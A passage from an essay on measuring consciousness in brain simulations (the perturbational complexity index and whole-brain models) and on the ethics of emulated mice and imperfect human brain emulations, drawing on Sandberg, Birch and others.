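5. Normalise the count. A table that is nearly all 0s compresses well whatever its pattern, so the researchers divide by its entropy, a measure of how evenly it mixes 1s and 0s.

If the table has L entries, a share p of them are 1s, and rebuilding it takes c pieces, then

PCI = c log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

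Compression can distinguish rows of digits that have the same entropy. For example, 0000000000111111 and 0001101001000101 have the same entropy because each contains six 1s. The algorithm reads a row from left to right and cuts off a piece as soon as its digits form a sequence that has not occurred earlier in the row. This divides the orderly row into three pieces (0, 0000000001 and the remainder) and the irregular row into six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and the remainder).

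A response can therefore score low because it stays in one place, or because many areas respond in the same way. Casali's team recorded both kinds of response in one person. The person scored 0.51 while awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response that scored 0.21. A much stronger pulse set off a slow wave across much of the sleeping brain, but this scored only 0.23.

| Condition | People | PCI |
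|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake but with no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

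No unconscious person scored above 0.31. One person scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, which suggests that the index tracks experience and not just responsiveness. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), an expert review, explains that the test does not depend on a patient's senses, muscles or willingness to take part, because the pulse acts directly on the cortex.

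Fifty-two people is a small sample, and Casali's team described the study as generating a hypothesis. Casarotto, Rosanova and colleagues then tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, before applying it to patients who could not (*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, 2016). In a separate sample of 24 patients, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) reports that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff (92 percent, close to the 94.7 percent found earlier). Four of 11 patients who showed no sign of awareness also scored above it. Those four could not say whether they were conscious, so the index may have been right or wrong about them.

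### Models of waking, sleep and coma

Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, modelled the human cortex as 68 regions. According to *High-Density Exploration of Activity States in a Multi-Area Brain Model*, which studies the same model, each region consists of seven equations for the average behaviour of 10,000 neurons. The connections between regions came from a brain scan. Goldman and colleagues switched the model between waking and sleep by changing one setting for adaptation, the tendency of neurons to become less excitable after firing. In living brains, acetylcholine and similar chemicals suppress adaptation during waking.

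With no adaptation, the regions were active out of step with each other, and their strongest rhythm was near 10 cycles per second, as in people who are awake and resting. With strong adaptation, their activity rose and fell together in slow waves, as in deep sleep. Goldman and colleagues then gave the model's right premotor cortex a 50-millisecond pulse, 40 times at each setting, and calculated the PCI. The PCI was typically higher in the waking-like state and dropped sharply as adaptation approached the sleep-like level.

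They had not adjusted the model to produce this drop, but they had chosen equations already known to generate both waking-like and sleep-like activity, so the result was not a complete surprise. They also calculated the index from the regions' firing rates instead of from EEG, so its values can't be compared directly with the 0.31 limit in people.

In *Awakening*, Deco, Cruzat and colleagues (2019) fitted their model much more directly. The model has 90 regions, each a simple oscillator that can produce either noise or a steady rhythm. They took fMRI recordings of people who had fallen asleep in the scanner and sorted the activity into three recurring patterns. Then they adjusted the strength of the model's connections until it showed each pattern about as often as the sleepers did, and made another version to match people who were awake.

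When Deco and colleagues stimulated the sleep version of the model, the mix of three patterns in its output moved towards that of waking. Strong stimulation of almost any pair of matching regions on the two sides of the brain could do this, and weak stimulation of four pairs together worked about as well. They call this awakening the model, but the change was in how often each pattern appeared.

Sanz Perl, Pallavicini and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbations in dynamical models of whole-brain activity*, used the same kind of oscillator, also with 90 regions. They fitted a separate version to the fMRI correlations for each of several states: wakefulness, three stages of sleep, two doses of propofol, and unresponsive and minimally conscious states after brain injury. The recordings came from 81 people. They then stimulated each version to see whether it would come to resemble another state.

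Deep sleep and general anaesthesia have similar PCI values, but stimulation could move the model of deep sleep to waking, while the models of anaesthesia and brain injury were more stable. This fits the fact that a loud noise wakes a sleeper but not a patient in surgery. Sanz Perl and colleagues fitted the models to correlations between brain regions, not to responses to stimulation, so the result is a partly independent test of the models. It suggests that a single scale of consciousness leaves out how easily a state can change.

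### Simulating correlates without capturing experience

Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, argue that large-scale brain simulations could help patients with disorders of consciousness without capturing experience. Their argument concerns neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal brain activity sufficient, under certain conditions, for a conscious state. A correlation leaves open whether the activity causes the experience, something else causes both, or the two are aspects of the same thing. A model that reproduces the correlate reproduces a pattern of brain activity, and concluding that experience comes with it requires a further theory.

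Farisco and colleagues support this with the case of a patient who seemed unresponsive but whose brain activity during a test resembled that of healthy people. Many patients who were clearly conscious failed the same test. These cases are weak support, because the unresponsive patient may have been conscious and the test may miss some conscious people.

The phrase "under certain conditions" in the definition is a better reason for caution. Researchers find correlates in living brains, so a correlate may not be sufficient for consciousness in a model with 90 oscillators, which reproduces almost nothing else about a brain. Farisco and colleagues think simulating consciousness may be possible in principle but see no way yet to capture what an experience is like. They do not claim that every simulation must be unconscious.

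None of this makes the models less useful in medicine. A modeller can record everything in a simulation, change any setting and repeat the experiment as often as necessary, without risk to a patient who cannot consent. *Re-awakening the brain* (2024) applies the method of Deco and colleagues to models of patients with disorders of consciousness. *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics* (2025) fits a model to each patient and simulates giving that patient LSD or psilocybin. Doctors would still have to test the predictions in real patients, whether or not the models felt anything.

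### How much a matching signal should change the probability

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a signal should count. The odds that a system is conscious, after someone observes the signal, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if the system is conscious / probability of the signal if it is not

Suppose a doctor thinks an unresponsive patient has a 20 percent chance of being conscious, which is odds of 1 to 4. The patient then scores above the PCI cutoff. If 92 percent of conscious patients and 5 percent of unconscious ones score that high, the likelihood ratio is about 18. The odds become 18 to 4, and the probability rises to 82 percent. (The 5 percent is an assumption, as are the starting probabilities in these examples.)

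Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance that the waking model of Deco and colleagues is conscious. The modellers adjusted it until it matched the recordings, and the same adjustments would have worked whether or not the model had experiences. If the chance of a match was 98 percent either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the match leaves the probability at 1 percent.

The PCI result of Goldman and colleagues might be stronger evidence because it could have failed to appear. Suppose it had an 80 percent chance of appearing in a conscious model and a 20 percent chance in an unconscious one. Because the result would be four times as likely in a conscious model, it would raise a starting probability of 1 percent that the model is conscious to about 3.9 percent. If the chance in an unconscious model were 60 percent, the probability would rise only to about 1.3 percent.

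It is hard to say which of these figures is closer to the truth. Researchers could estimate how often unconscious people score high by testing volunteers in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, but nobody has a collection of brain models that everyone agrees are unconscious. Even software unrelated to brains might score high. For example, a weather model restarted many times from the same conditions could respond to a simulated gust of wind with a widespread and irregular pattern.

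The estimate therefore has to come from a theory. Someone who thinks complex interaction produces experience would expect few unconscious systems to show it. A workspace theorist would expect many, because regions can interact in complex ways without carrying any content to broadcast. Someone certain no program could be conscious starts with a probability of zero, which stays at zero when multiplied by any ratio.

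Finding several signals in the same model may also add less evidence than it seems to, because the signals can share a cause. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) reports that, in a large-scale brain model, a single regime of activity can produce both complex responses to stimulation and complex spontaneous activity. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the two signals were independent would count the same cause twice.

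Goldman and colleagues also compared two settings of one model. Their result may be evidence that the model, if it has any experience, has more in the waking-like state, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has experience at all.

### Pain-like behaviour

Suppose a virtual animal pulls its leg away from a simulated hot surface. If a programmer wrote a rule to retract the leg above a certain temperature, or trained the model until it did so, the movement would appear whether or not the model felt pain, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. The same is true of any behaviour Eon's virtual fly acquired from the training that joined its brain to its body.

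If the withdrawal emerged from copied wiring without training, it would be better evidence that the copy was faithful. It would still be poor evidence of pain, because the human spinal cord can pull a foot away from a sharp object without help from the brain, and someone with a severed spinal cord may make this movement without feeling anything.

Behaviour that a simple reflex cannot produce would be more informative. A virtual animal might protect an injured leg for hours, or cross a hot surface to reach food only when it was very hungry. Its makers could simulate a painkiller and check whether these behaviours faded while ordinary movement continued. If they found all this without having fitted the model to produce it, that would suggest the model contains a copy of whatever produces the behaviour in the real animal. They would still need to know whether the real animal feels pain, which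 is uncertain for a fly, and whether the copied processes are enough for pain in a computer.

A lack of reaction can also mislead. A detailed model of the brain's pain pathways with no simulated muscles could not withdraw from anything, so its failure to react, like a paralysed patient's, would not show that it felt no pain.

### A report from a human emulation

A language model can produce the sentence "I am conscious" because it was trained on human writing that contains many sentences like it. It would probably do so whether or not it had experiences. An emulation built only from a brain scan and measurements of how neurons behave would not have had that training. If it made a similar report, the most likely explanation would be that it reproduces the processes that lead people to talk about their experiences.

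Even a perfect copy's report of experience is not direct evidence that it has any. The copy would say what the original person would have said, and Chalmers and Searle could agree on this while disagreeing about whether the copy felt anything. The report can help show whether the copying worked, but someone who already knew the copy was perfect would learn nothing from it.

For example, someone might think there is a 50 percent chance that copying each neuron's causal role is enough for consciousness, and a 30 percent chance that a particular emulation has copied those roles correctly. If the emulation is conscious only when both are true, the probability that it is conscious is 15 percent. The emulation then describes, in detail and without prompting, how things look and feel to it. This has a 95 percent chance of happening if the copying worked and a 10 percent chance if it did not. The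 probability that the copying worked therefore rises from 30 to 80 percent, and the probability that the emulation is conscious rises from 15 to 40 percent.

More reports could raise it towards 50 percent but no further, because they cannot test whether copying neurons is enough.

Most of this increase depends on the 10 percent chance that a failed copy would talk convincingly. If engineers had tuned the emulation on recordings of the person, or used a language model to fill gaps in the scan, even a failed copy might talk convincingly. Its report of experience would then be little better as evidence than an imitation.

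An emulation might also repeat from memory what the original person used to say about consciousness, so questions about new experiences would be a better test. Researchers could show it an unfamiliar optical illusion, or silence part of its simulated visual cortex without warning, and ask what it sees. If its answers changed as a person's would, its reports would depend on its current processing, as human reports do. A convincing imitation might give the right answer about the illusion, but there would be no reason for it to report losing part of its visual field when researchers silenced the corresponding simulated neurons.

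### What each view accepts as evidence

People who think the right architecture is enough for consciousness would look for signs that contents compete and that the winning content reaches the rest of the system. A high PCI is compatible with this but does not show it. Human-like mistakes that nobody had built in would be more persuasive. For example, a model that regularly missed a second stimulus soon after detecting the first would suggest a workspace with limited capacity.

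For those who think each neuron's role must be copied, the main evidence is whether the emulated neurons respond to their inputs as the originals do, especially in situations the modellers did not use for fitting. Brain signals, behaviour and reports are ways to check this. A match in fMRI is a weak check because many arrangements of neurons could produce the same averages. A mismatch can be more informative. If an emulation's perturbational complexity index (PCI) stayed low when it was supposed to be awake, its makers would have reason to suspect an error in the copy or a missing neuromodulator.

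People who believe that no digital copy would be conscious want evidence about the machine itself. Tononi co-wrote Casali's PCI paper, but according to his integrated information theory, a PCI calculated from simulated regions does not measure the computer. Someone would have to disturb the computer's physical circuits and record how they affected one another. Seth would want to know whether the system had to keep itself alive, and Searle whether it had the brain's causal powers. A convincing report of experience from the program would give none of them much reason to change their minds.

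## What modellers may owe to animal and partial brain models

Modellers will probably have to decide how to treat a simulated mouse before anyone can show whether it has experiences. They also need some idea of what would give it moral status. Philosophers disagree about this, and different views make different parts of a model important.

### What might give a model moral status

Sentience is the least disputed basis for moral status, since nearly all philosophers accept that a being that can feel pain or pleasure matters for its own sake. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. If sentience is what counts, the important parts of a model are those that could make a state feel good or bad, such as pain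 pathways, reward and aversion systems, and perhaps the brainstem circuits that control arousal. Even a flawless emulation of the visual cortex would lack all of these if it included no other brain region.

Some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status, even in a being for which nothing feels good or bad. An emulated visual cortex might then have moral status, if it were conscious. Its makers could not make it suffer, so it is hard to say what they would owe it. At most, they might have a reason not to switch it off.

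A being with no experiences might also have moral status because it has goals that others can frustrate. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, is agnostic about whether moral status requires experience. If it doesn't, the important parts of a model are those that set goals, learn from results and choose between actions. Spaun learns which choices bring a reward, and the simulated worm steers towards a chemical, so both have a little of this kind of agency. But a thermostat arguably has a goal too, so anyone who holds this view has to say how much agency is enough.

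The Virtual Epileptic Patient has none of these parts, although one of its regions is labelled the insula, which is involved in pain in people.

### Sandberg's principle of assuming the most

Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he began thinking about the ethics of brain models one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

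*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers what researchers would owe to virtual laboratory animals. Computer models may replace many animal experiments. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of Sandberg's talks, says an emulation would be the end point of this trend and "the ideal lab animal". Researchers could undo any injury to it by loading a saved copy. But the more faithful the emulation, the more likely it is to include whatever makes an experiment painful for a living mouse.

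Sandberg does not expect anyone to prove whether software can suffer, so he proposes the principle of assuming the most. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as saying that researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. If they would give a living mouse an anaesthetic before an operation, they should give the emulated mouse something equivalent. Researchers can follow this principle without claiming that the emulated mouse is sentient.

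He also argues that pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. This argument concerns the character of the person doing the pinching, so it would apply even if the emulation felt nothing.

As safeguards, Sandberg suggests using virtual painkillers and leaving pain systems out of the model. Researchers could create a virtual painkiller by holding certain neurons' activity at zero, without having to imitate a real drug or the side effects it might have on breathing or the liver. *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's summary of the paper, also raises the questions of how to give an emulation a good quality of life and when it is acceptable to "kill" or "revive" one.

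Deleting an emulated mouse may be less serious than killing a real one. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and it permanently ends experience and identity. Stopping an emulation need not involve suffering, and it is not permanent if a saved copy exists. Someone who thinks only suffering matters would not object to painlessly deleting every copy, but someone who thinks a mouse has an interest in continuing to live might object, and might also find a saved copy inadequate if nobody ever runs it.

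In *Ethics of brain emulation*, a LessWrong discussion of a draft of the paper, one commenter said a paper about software suffering was hard to take seriously when it never defined suffering. Another replied that the standard definition of pain, which refers to an unpleasant experience, may mean nothing to someone who has never had one. The missing definition is not a serious problem for Sandberg's principle, because the principle gives an emulated animal the protections that people already think the real animal deserves.

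### Why the principle needs a threshold

Because the principle applies to any emulated system, it has implausible results for coarse models of people. The reduced version of the Virtual Epileptic Patient represents a human being with only 324 equations. Read literally, the principle would require researchers to treat those equations as they would treat the patient. They could not cause a seizure in the model for research without consent, practise an operation on it or delete it. Dollomaja and colleagues released data on 30 virtual patients for anyone to use, and hardly anyone would say that this wronged the virtual patients.

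A model of brain regions can count as an emulation at its own level of detail, though Sandberg could reply that the epilepsy model is not one. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) suggest that some coarse-grained emulations could arrive sooner than fine-grained ones. The principle therefore needs a threshold below which it does not apply. The table compares four candidates.

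| Threshold | Epilepsy model | Digital Twin Brain | Eon's virtual fly | Neuron-by-neuron mouse that behaves like a mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million neurons | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimal brain emulation, as defined in 2025 | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The animal's own signs of sentience, without training | No | No | Not shown | Yes |
| A workspace or similar architecture | No | Not shown | Not shown | Probably |

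Neuron count is easy to measure but a poor guide to which models may warrant moral concern. The Digital Twin Brain would meet a threshold based on neuron count, even though its wiring is largely random. CyberChild, a simulated infant, had only 21 neurons in each brain region, yet Sandberg has worried about it because it linked many regions into something more like a whole organism than Spaun is.

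The definition of a minimal brain emulation is a better threshold, because it requires accurate wiring and nearly every neuron. But it is meant to describe biological detail, and it would exempt a successor to Spaun with a rich workspace but few realistic neurons. A behavioural threshold could exempt a model that can't act because it has no body. The reliability of a threshold based on architecture depends on the theory of consciousness behind it.

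The last three thresholds have different weaknesses, so a laboratory could reasonably apply Sandberg's principle to any model that meets at least one of them. That would protect the emulated mouse without restricting research on the epilepsy model.

### Birch's proportionate precautions

Birch's approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) is more flexible than Sandberg's. He explains in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) that policymakers should ask whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. For a system to be a candidate, the evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and must be sufficient to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority does not meet both conditions, but further research could plausibly change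 its classification.

Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as sentience candidates, and nematode worms and insect larvae as investigation priorities. He thinks a full emulation of the nematode *C. elegans* would also be an investigation priority. He would treat a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it reproduced the behaviour that made the living animal one. He accepts that sentience might depend on smaller details than reproducing behaviour requires, but he thinks it would be wrong to gamble that it does.

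The animal's age could matter too. Researchers are closer to being able to emulate a larval zebrafish than an adult one, and Birch says further research on vertebrate sentience should focus on juveniles and larvae.

Birch's most relevant proposal for partial models concerns neural organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. An organoid becomes a candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. If the same rule applied to software, a detailed model of the cortex alone would not qualify, but connecting it to a working model of the brainstem could change that. The 68-region model by Goldman and colleagues would not qualify either, because it switches between waking and sleep only when a researcher changes a setting.

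A candidate does not automatically get the full protections of its original. Birch would have citizens' panels judge whether each proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. A precaution is not reasonably necessary if another permissible measure would reduce the risk enough while doing less harm. For example, a panel might reject a ban on surgery experiments with emulated mice if virtual painkillers would be adequate.

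The epilepsy model meets neither of Birch's conditions for a sentience candidate. There is no good evidence that it is sentient, and nobody could say what would help or hurt it, so nobody could design a precaution.

### A moratorium or a system of monitoring

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. According to *The problem of artificial suffering*, a critical summary of his paper, he fears a vast increase in suffering as conscious machines multiply. Birch compares this with intensive chicken farming, which would have been much easier for governments to prevent in the 1950s than to stop now.

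Birch doubts that anyone could decide fairly what the ban should cover. Few AI researchers believe their work could create sentience, so a ban on knowingly creating it would not affect them, just as a rule against knowingly driving dangerously would not stop a drunk driver who feels fine. The ban could instead cover only work with a clear path to a sentience candidate, including neuron-by-neuron emulation of any species that is already a candidate. This would probably stop work on Shiu's model of the adult fly, but research on the worm and the epilepsy model could continue. Birch thinks a moratorium is worth discussing but leans towards milder measures, because emulations could teach researchers a great deal and might eventually replace living animals in research.

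Saad and Bradley (2022), in *Digital suffering*, suggest that digital minds might have more bad experiences than all the animals that have ever lived, because they could be easy to copy and could run much faster than brains. They might also suffer in ways that are worse than anything animals can feel. Saad and Bradley define suffering as unpleasant experience that is morally bad to cause unless something else justifies it. By this definition, someone enjoying a very spicy meal may be in mild pain without suffering.

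They propose a strategy with three steps:

1. **Access.** Create an advanced digital system only if a version of Chalmers's dancing qualia argument connects it to an ordinary human brain, so that its functional states reveal its experiences.
2. **Monitor.** Find out which functional states it is likely to enter when in use.
3. **Prevent.** Stop it from entering states that indicate suffering.

Metzinger's moratorium would probably stop whole-brain emulation. But Saad and Bradley think their own strategy gives a moral reason to prefer emulation to other ways of building digital minds, because emulations are more likely to pass the strategy's first step.

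Their strategy is less useful for the models discussed here. Replacing neurons with averages over large populations would change a person's behaviour, so a neural mass model could not pass the first step that way. The strategy would then forbid the model if it counted as advanced, even though a more detailed and more plausibly conscious model might be allowed. An emulated mouse might not pass either, because it is unclear what series of small changes could connect it to a human brain. If Schwitzgebel is right that people could fail to notice large changes in their experience, the monitoring would also be unreliable.

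Bradley and Saad (2025) are more cautious, arguing that developers should delay creating any AI system that merits moral consideration, including an emulation, until they can resolve the ethical problems of controlling it.

### Weighing virtual mice against living ones

Protecting virtual epilepsy patients as if they were people could delay research that might help real ones. Researchers who use animals generally accept three aims, which Savulescu lists in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*: replacing sentient animals where possible, reducing their number, and refining techniques so that the animals suffer less. A virtual mouse that feels nothing would clearly serve the first aim. If strict rules made virtual mice too expensive or slow to use, researchers might keep using living ones.

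A simple calculation can help with this choice, although its inputs are guesses. Suppose that a laboratory wants to run painful drug tests on a virtual mouse and assumes that:

- the virtual mouse has a 0.1 percent chance of being sentient
- the tests will take 100,000 runs
- if the virtual mouse is sentient, each run causes as much suffering as the same test would cause one living mouse
- the work will spare 500 living mice, all of which would have suffered

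The expected harm is 0.001 × 100,000, or 100 times the suffering of one living mouse. That is less than the suffering of the 500 mice spared, so the virtual tests look better. The harms are equal when the chance of sentience is 0.5 percent (500 divided by 100,000). The table shows that changing one or two assumptions can reverse the result. In the table, a run a tenth as long is assumed to cause a tenth as much suffering.

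| Assumptions | Expected harm to virtual mice | Living mice spared | Less expected suffering with |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 500 | Virtual mice |
| 1% chance of sentience | 1,000 | 500 | Living mice |
| One million runs | 1,000 | 500 | Living mice |
| 1% chance, runs a tenth as long | 100 | 500 | Virtual mice |
| Virtual tests replace only 50 living mice | 100 | 50 | Living mice |

Nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of sentience from a 1 percent chance, so the calculation can't be used to decide whether the virtual tests are acceptable. It is more useful for showing what a laboratory can control. The laboratory can't easily change the probability that the mouse is sentient, but it can avoid unnecessary runs and check whether the virtual tests are replacing living animals. The last row may be realistic at first because, according to Sandberg, as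 reported by Gizmodo, developing accurate simulations of animals will probably require tests on living ones.

An average of 100 can also be misleading, because either all 100,000 runs cause suffering or none do, depending on whether the virtual mouse is sentient. Someone especially worried about rare disasters might reject the virtual tests even though they do better on average.

The calculation also leaves out patients. If the virtual tests led to a treatment that spared 10,000 people a month of severe pain, this benefit could easily outweigh the harm to any of the mice. But a model that predicted drug effects badly might bring no benefit.

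If a laboratory counts every nonzero probability of suffering, the expected harm from enough runs will outweigh any benefit. Suppose someone gives the epilepsy model a one in a billion chance of suffering during each simulated seizure. A trillion simulated seizures would then have the same expected harm as 1,000 seizures that involve suffering. But no evidence supports the one in a billion figure, and a similar guess could justify protecting a weather forecast. Birch's requirement of a "realistic possibility" avoids this problem by excluding such cases before anyone calculates expected harm.

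### Leaving parts out

A modeller could try to prevent suffering by leaving the pain system out of a model. This might have little effect on a study of vision or balance. But pain affects sleep, movement, learning and appetite, so a virtual mouse without it might respond to an injury or a toxic drug in misleading ways. Pain processing also shares brain areas with attention and emotion, so a modeller may be unable to remove it without disrupting them. Even a successful removal would leave hunger, fear and other possible sources of suffering.

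Omitting the pain system would usually defeat the purpose of a pain study, since a painkiller can't be shown to relieve pain in a model that has none. Omitting only the part that makes pain unpleasant might sometimes work. Some people with brain damage report that they feel pain but do not mind it, which suggests that the brain handles the unpleasantness of pain partly separately from its location and strength. A model without the unpleasant part could help researchers study how the brain locates an injury, but it would be much less useful for testing whether a drug makes pain more bearable.

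Studies of depression have the same problem. Researchers would want to know why an animal stops seeking rewards or gives up after repeated failure. Removing the systems for reward and aversion might prevent suffering, but it would also remove what they wanted to study.

Modelling only part of the nervous system is often a better option. Some drugs stop pain signals before they reach the brain. A laboratory could test these on a model of the nerves and spinal cord, and measure how much of the signal gets through. This model would be much less likely to be sentient than an emulation of the whole mouse, although researchers couldn't use it to study how the drug affected behaviour. They could use partial models to reject most candidate drugs, then test only the remaining few on a whole-animal model.

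Shorter runs would reduce the suffering in a sentient model, but a few seconds could still be enough for severe pain. Short runs also can't show how chronic pain or depression develops over weeks. A laboratory could simulate those weeks once, save the result and start every drug test from there, but each test would then start with a simulated mouse that might already be suffering.

A laboratory could also set the software to stop a run when activity resembling severe distress lasts longer than the experiment requires, which is close to Saad and Bradley's third step. The method depends on knowing which patterns indicate distress in the living animal, and it would fail if the emulation suffered in some other way.

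### Whether animal-research law covers software

Laws on animal experiments do not seem to apply to emulations. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, the United Kingdom requires a licence for every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses. An emulated mouse is not a living vertebrate, however closely it resembles one. Researchers would need a licence to collect data for the emulation by experimenting on living mice, but apparently not to run experiments on the emulation that would be illegal on those mice.

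The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes giving AI systems that may be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch objects that this could mean very little protection, because many countries protect sentient animals poorly. Even the British licensing law does not cover insects, so under equal treatment it would not protect a virtual fly either.

Birch proposes a licensing scheme for companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating an artificial sentience candidate. A company would have to follow a code of practice, which might require it to:

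- explain why the possible benefits, such as replacing animal research, justify the risks
- submit that explanation to an independent panel
- immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal
- report how many sentience candidates it creates, and of what kinds

Companies may resist revealing this much about their work. Birch points out that panels reviewing animal research in the UK already see confidential details and have a strict duty not to disclose them. Without waiting for a new law, a university could ask the committee that reviews its experiments on living mice to review those on virtual mice too.

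## Imperfect copies of human brains

The first human emulation would probably be flawed. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". A nearly faithful copy might be worse off than either a coarse model or a perfect copy. A model as coarse as the Virtual Epileptic Patient almost certainly has no experiences to protect, and a perfect copy of a healthy adult could say what it wanted. A nearly faithful copy could be conscious and confused or in pain, but unable to explain what was wrong. It also could not leave, since it would exist only on a computer that someone else controlled.

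### A model of a disease and a copy of a patient

The Virtual Epileptic Patient reproduces a patient's seizures, but it has no memories, sensations or fear of the next seizure. On most views of consciousness, it isn't conscious, so a researcher can trigger seizures in it repeatedly without harming anyone.

An emulation of the same patient's whole brain would reproduce the seizures and nearly everything else the brain does. If the emulation were conscious, a researcher who triggered a seizure in it would be giving a seizure to someone with epilepsy, even if the traces on the screen looked the same as the coarse model's.

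A faithful copy would normally include the original's disorders. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, say that an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too, because the aim is to match the original, not to score well. Copying could also introduce disorders that the original never had, and repairing those would make the emulation more faithful. Curing its dyslexia would make it less faithful, but the emulation might still want the cure, and its makers' interest in fidelity would be a poor reason to refuse.

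### How a copy loses accuracy

Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, treat the feasibility of whole-brain emulation as an axiom. They also say, without argument, that a running emulation would have sensations and self-awareness. Their paper is more useful on how the makers of an emulation would have to trade accuracy against cost.

The scan can introduce errors. When researchers checked the wiring diagram of a fruit fly larva by hand, they found signs that the reconstruction had missed some synapses. If synapses store memories, similar omissions in a human scan could distort the emulation's memories or leave it with amnesia for parts of the original's life. Running the reconstruction software for longer would recover more synapses, but each extra hour would recover fewer than the last.

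The more redundancy the brain has, the less a missed synapse matters. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex of mice. This destroyed thousands of synapses, yet the neurons still responded to much the same orientations as before. That is encouraging, but a memory of a single afternoon may be stored less redundantly than the ability to detect a tilted line. The pattern of errors also matters, because losing 1 percent of synapses at random might slightly weaken many memories, while losing the same number from one damaged slice could remove some memories completely.

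The software introduces further errors. A brain changes continuously, but a digital computer has to advance the emulation in small jumps. For example, suppose that a neuron's voltage is decaying towards its resting value and should have 36.8 percent of the distance left to go after 10 milliseconds. The simplest method, with steps of 1 millisecond, reduces the distance by a tenth ten times and gives 34.9 percent. Shorter steps give better answers:

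| Time step (milliseconds) | Steps needed | Distance left | Error relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 34.9% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 35.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.125 | 80 | 36.6% | 0.6% |

Halving the time step doubles the computation and, with this method, roughly halves the error. The first halving adds 10 steps and removes more than 2.5 percentage points of error, while the last adds 40 steps and removes less than one point. Better methods have smaller errors, but halving the step still roughly doubles the computation. If a computer could only just run an emulation in real time, halving the step would make an hour's conversation take two hours, unless the operator bought about twice as much hardware.

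Time steps that are too long can make an emulation less precise. They can also make simulated neurons fire together when they should not, so the emulation could develop abnormal brain activity that the original never had.

Designers of an emulation must also choose how precisely to store numbers. Computers commonly use 64 bits per number, but some neural models use 8 bits or even one. Storing one strength for each of the human cortex's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take 800 terabytes at 64 bits and 100 terabytes at 8. But 8 bits allow only 256 different strengths. With simple rounding, a synapse that should strengthen by a thousandth of its range would not change, so an emulation could lose small steps in learning.

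Modellers also have to decide how many compartments to divide each neuron into. Software can turn a detailed scan of one cell into thousands of compartments, which modellers can then merge to save computation. The error grows gradually as they merge more compartments, so there is no obvious place to stop. A simplified neuron that responds accurately to one pattern of inputs may respond inaccurately to a more complex one.

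Linssen and Koene warn that errors too small to notice individually could matter in combination. They compare these errors to the hundreds of genetic variants linked to intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Researchers partly understand what one gene, COMT, does. It affects how quickly the front of the brain breaks down dopamine, and one common variant is associated with better working memory. An emulation that gave everyone the same dopamine chemistry might run well but lose this difference between people.

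### Testing skills as well as neural activity

Linssen and Koene propose testing fidelity partly through neural activity, including how often and how regularly neurons spike and how strongly different neurons' activity is correlated. But nobody can yet tell what spikes mean in general, and an emulation with realistic firing rates could still be unable to recognise its own daughter.

They would therefore also test what the emulation can do. In an N-back test, it would watch a series of letters and respond whenever one matched the letter shown, say, three places earlier. In the Stroop test, it would name the ink colour of a word such as "red" while ignoring what the word means. Other tests would cover planning, solving mazes, language, manual dexterity and social understanding. Some would be personal, such as questions about the original's private memories or professional expertise.

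Comparing scores would require testing the original before the scan. Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation soon after it starts, because life without a biological body might change its personality and goals. A difference found a year later could come from those experiences rather than a bad copy.

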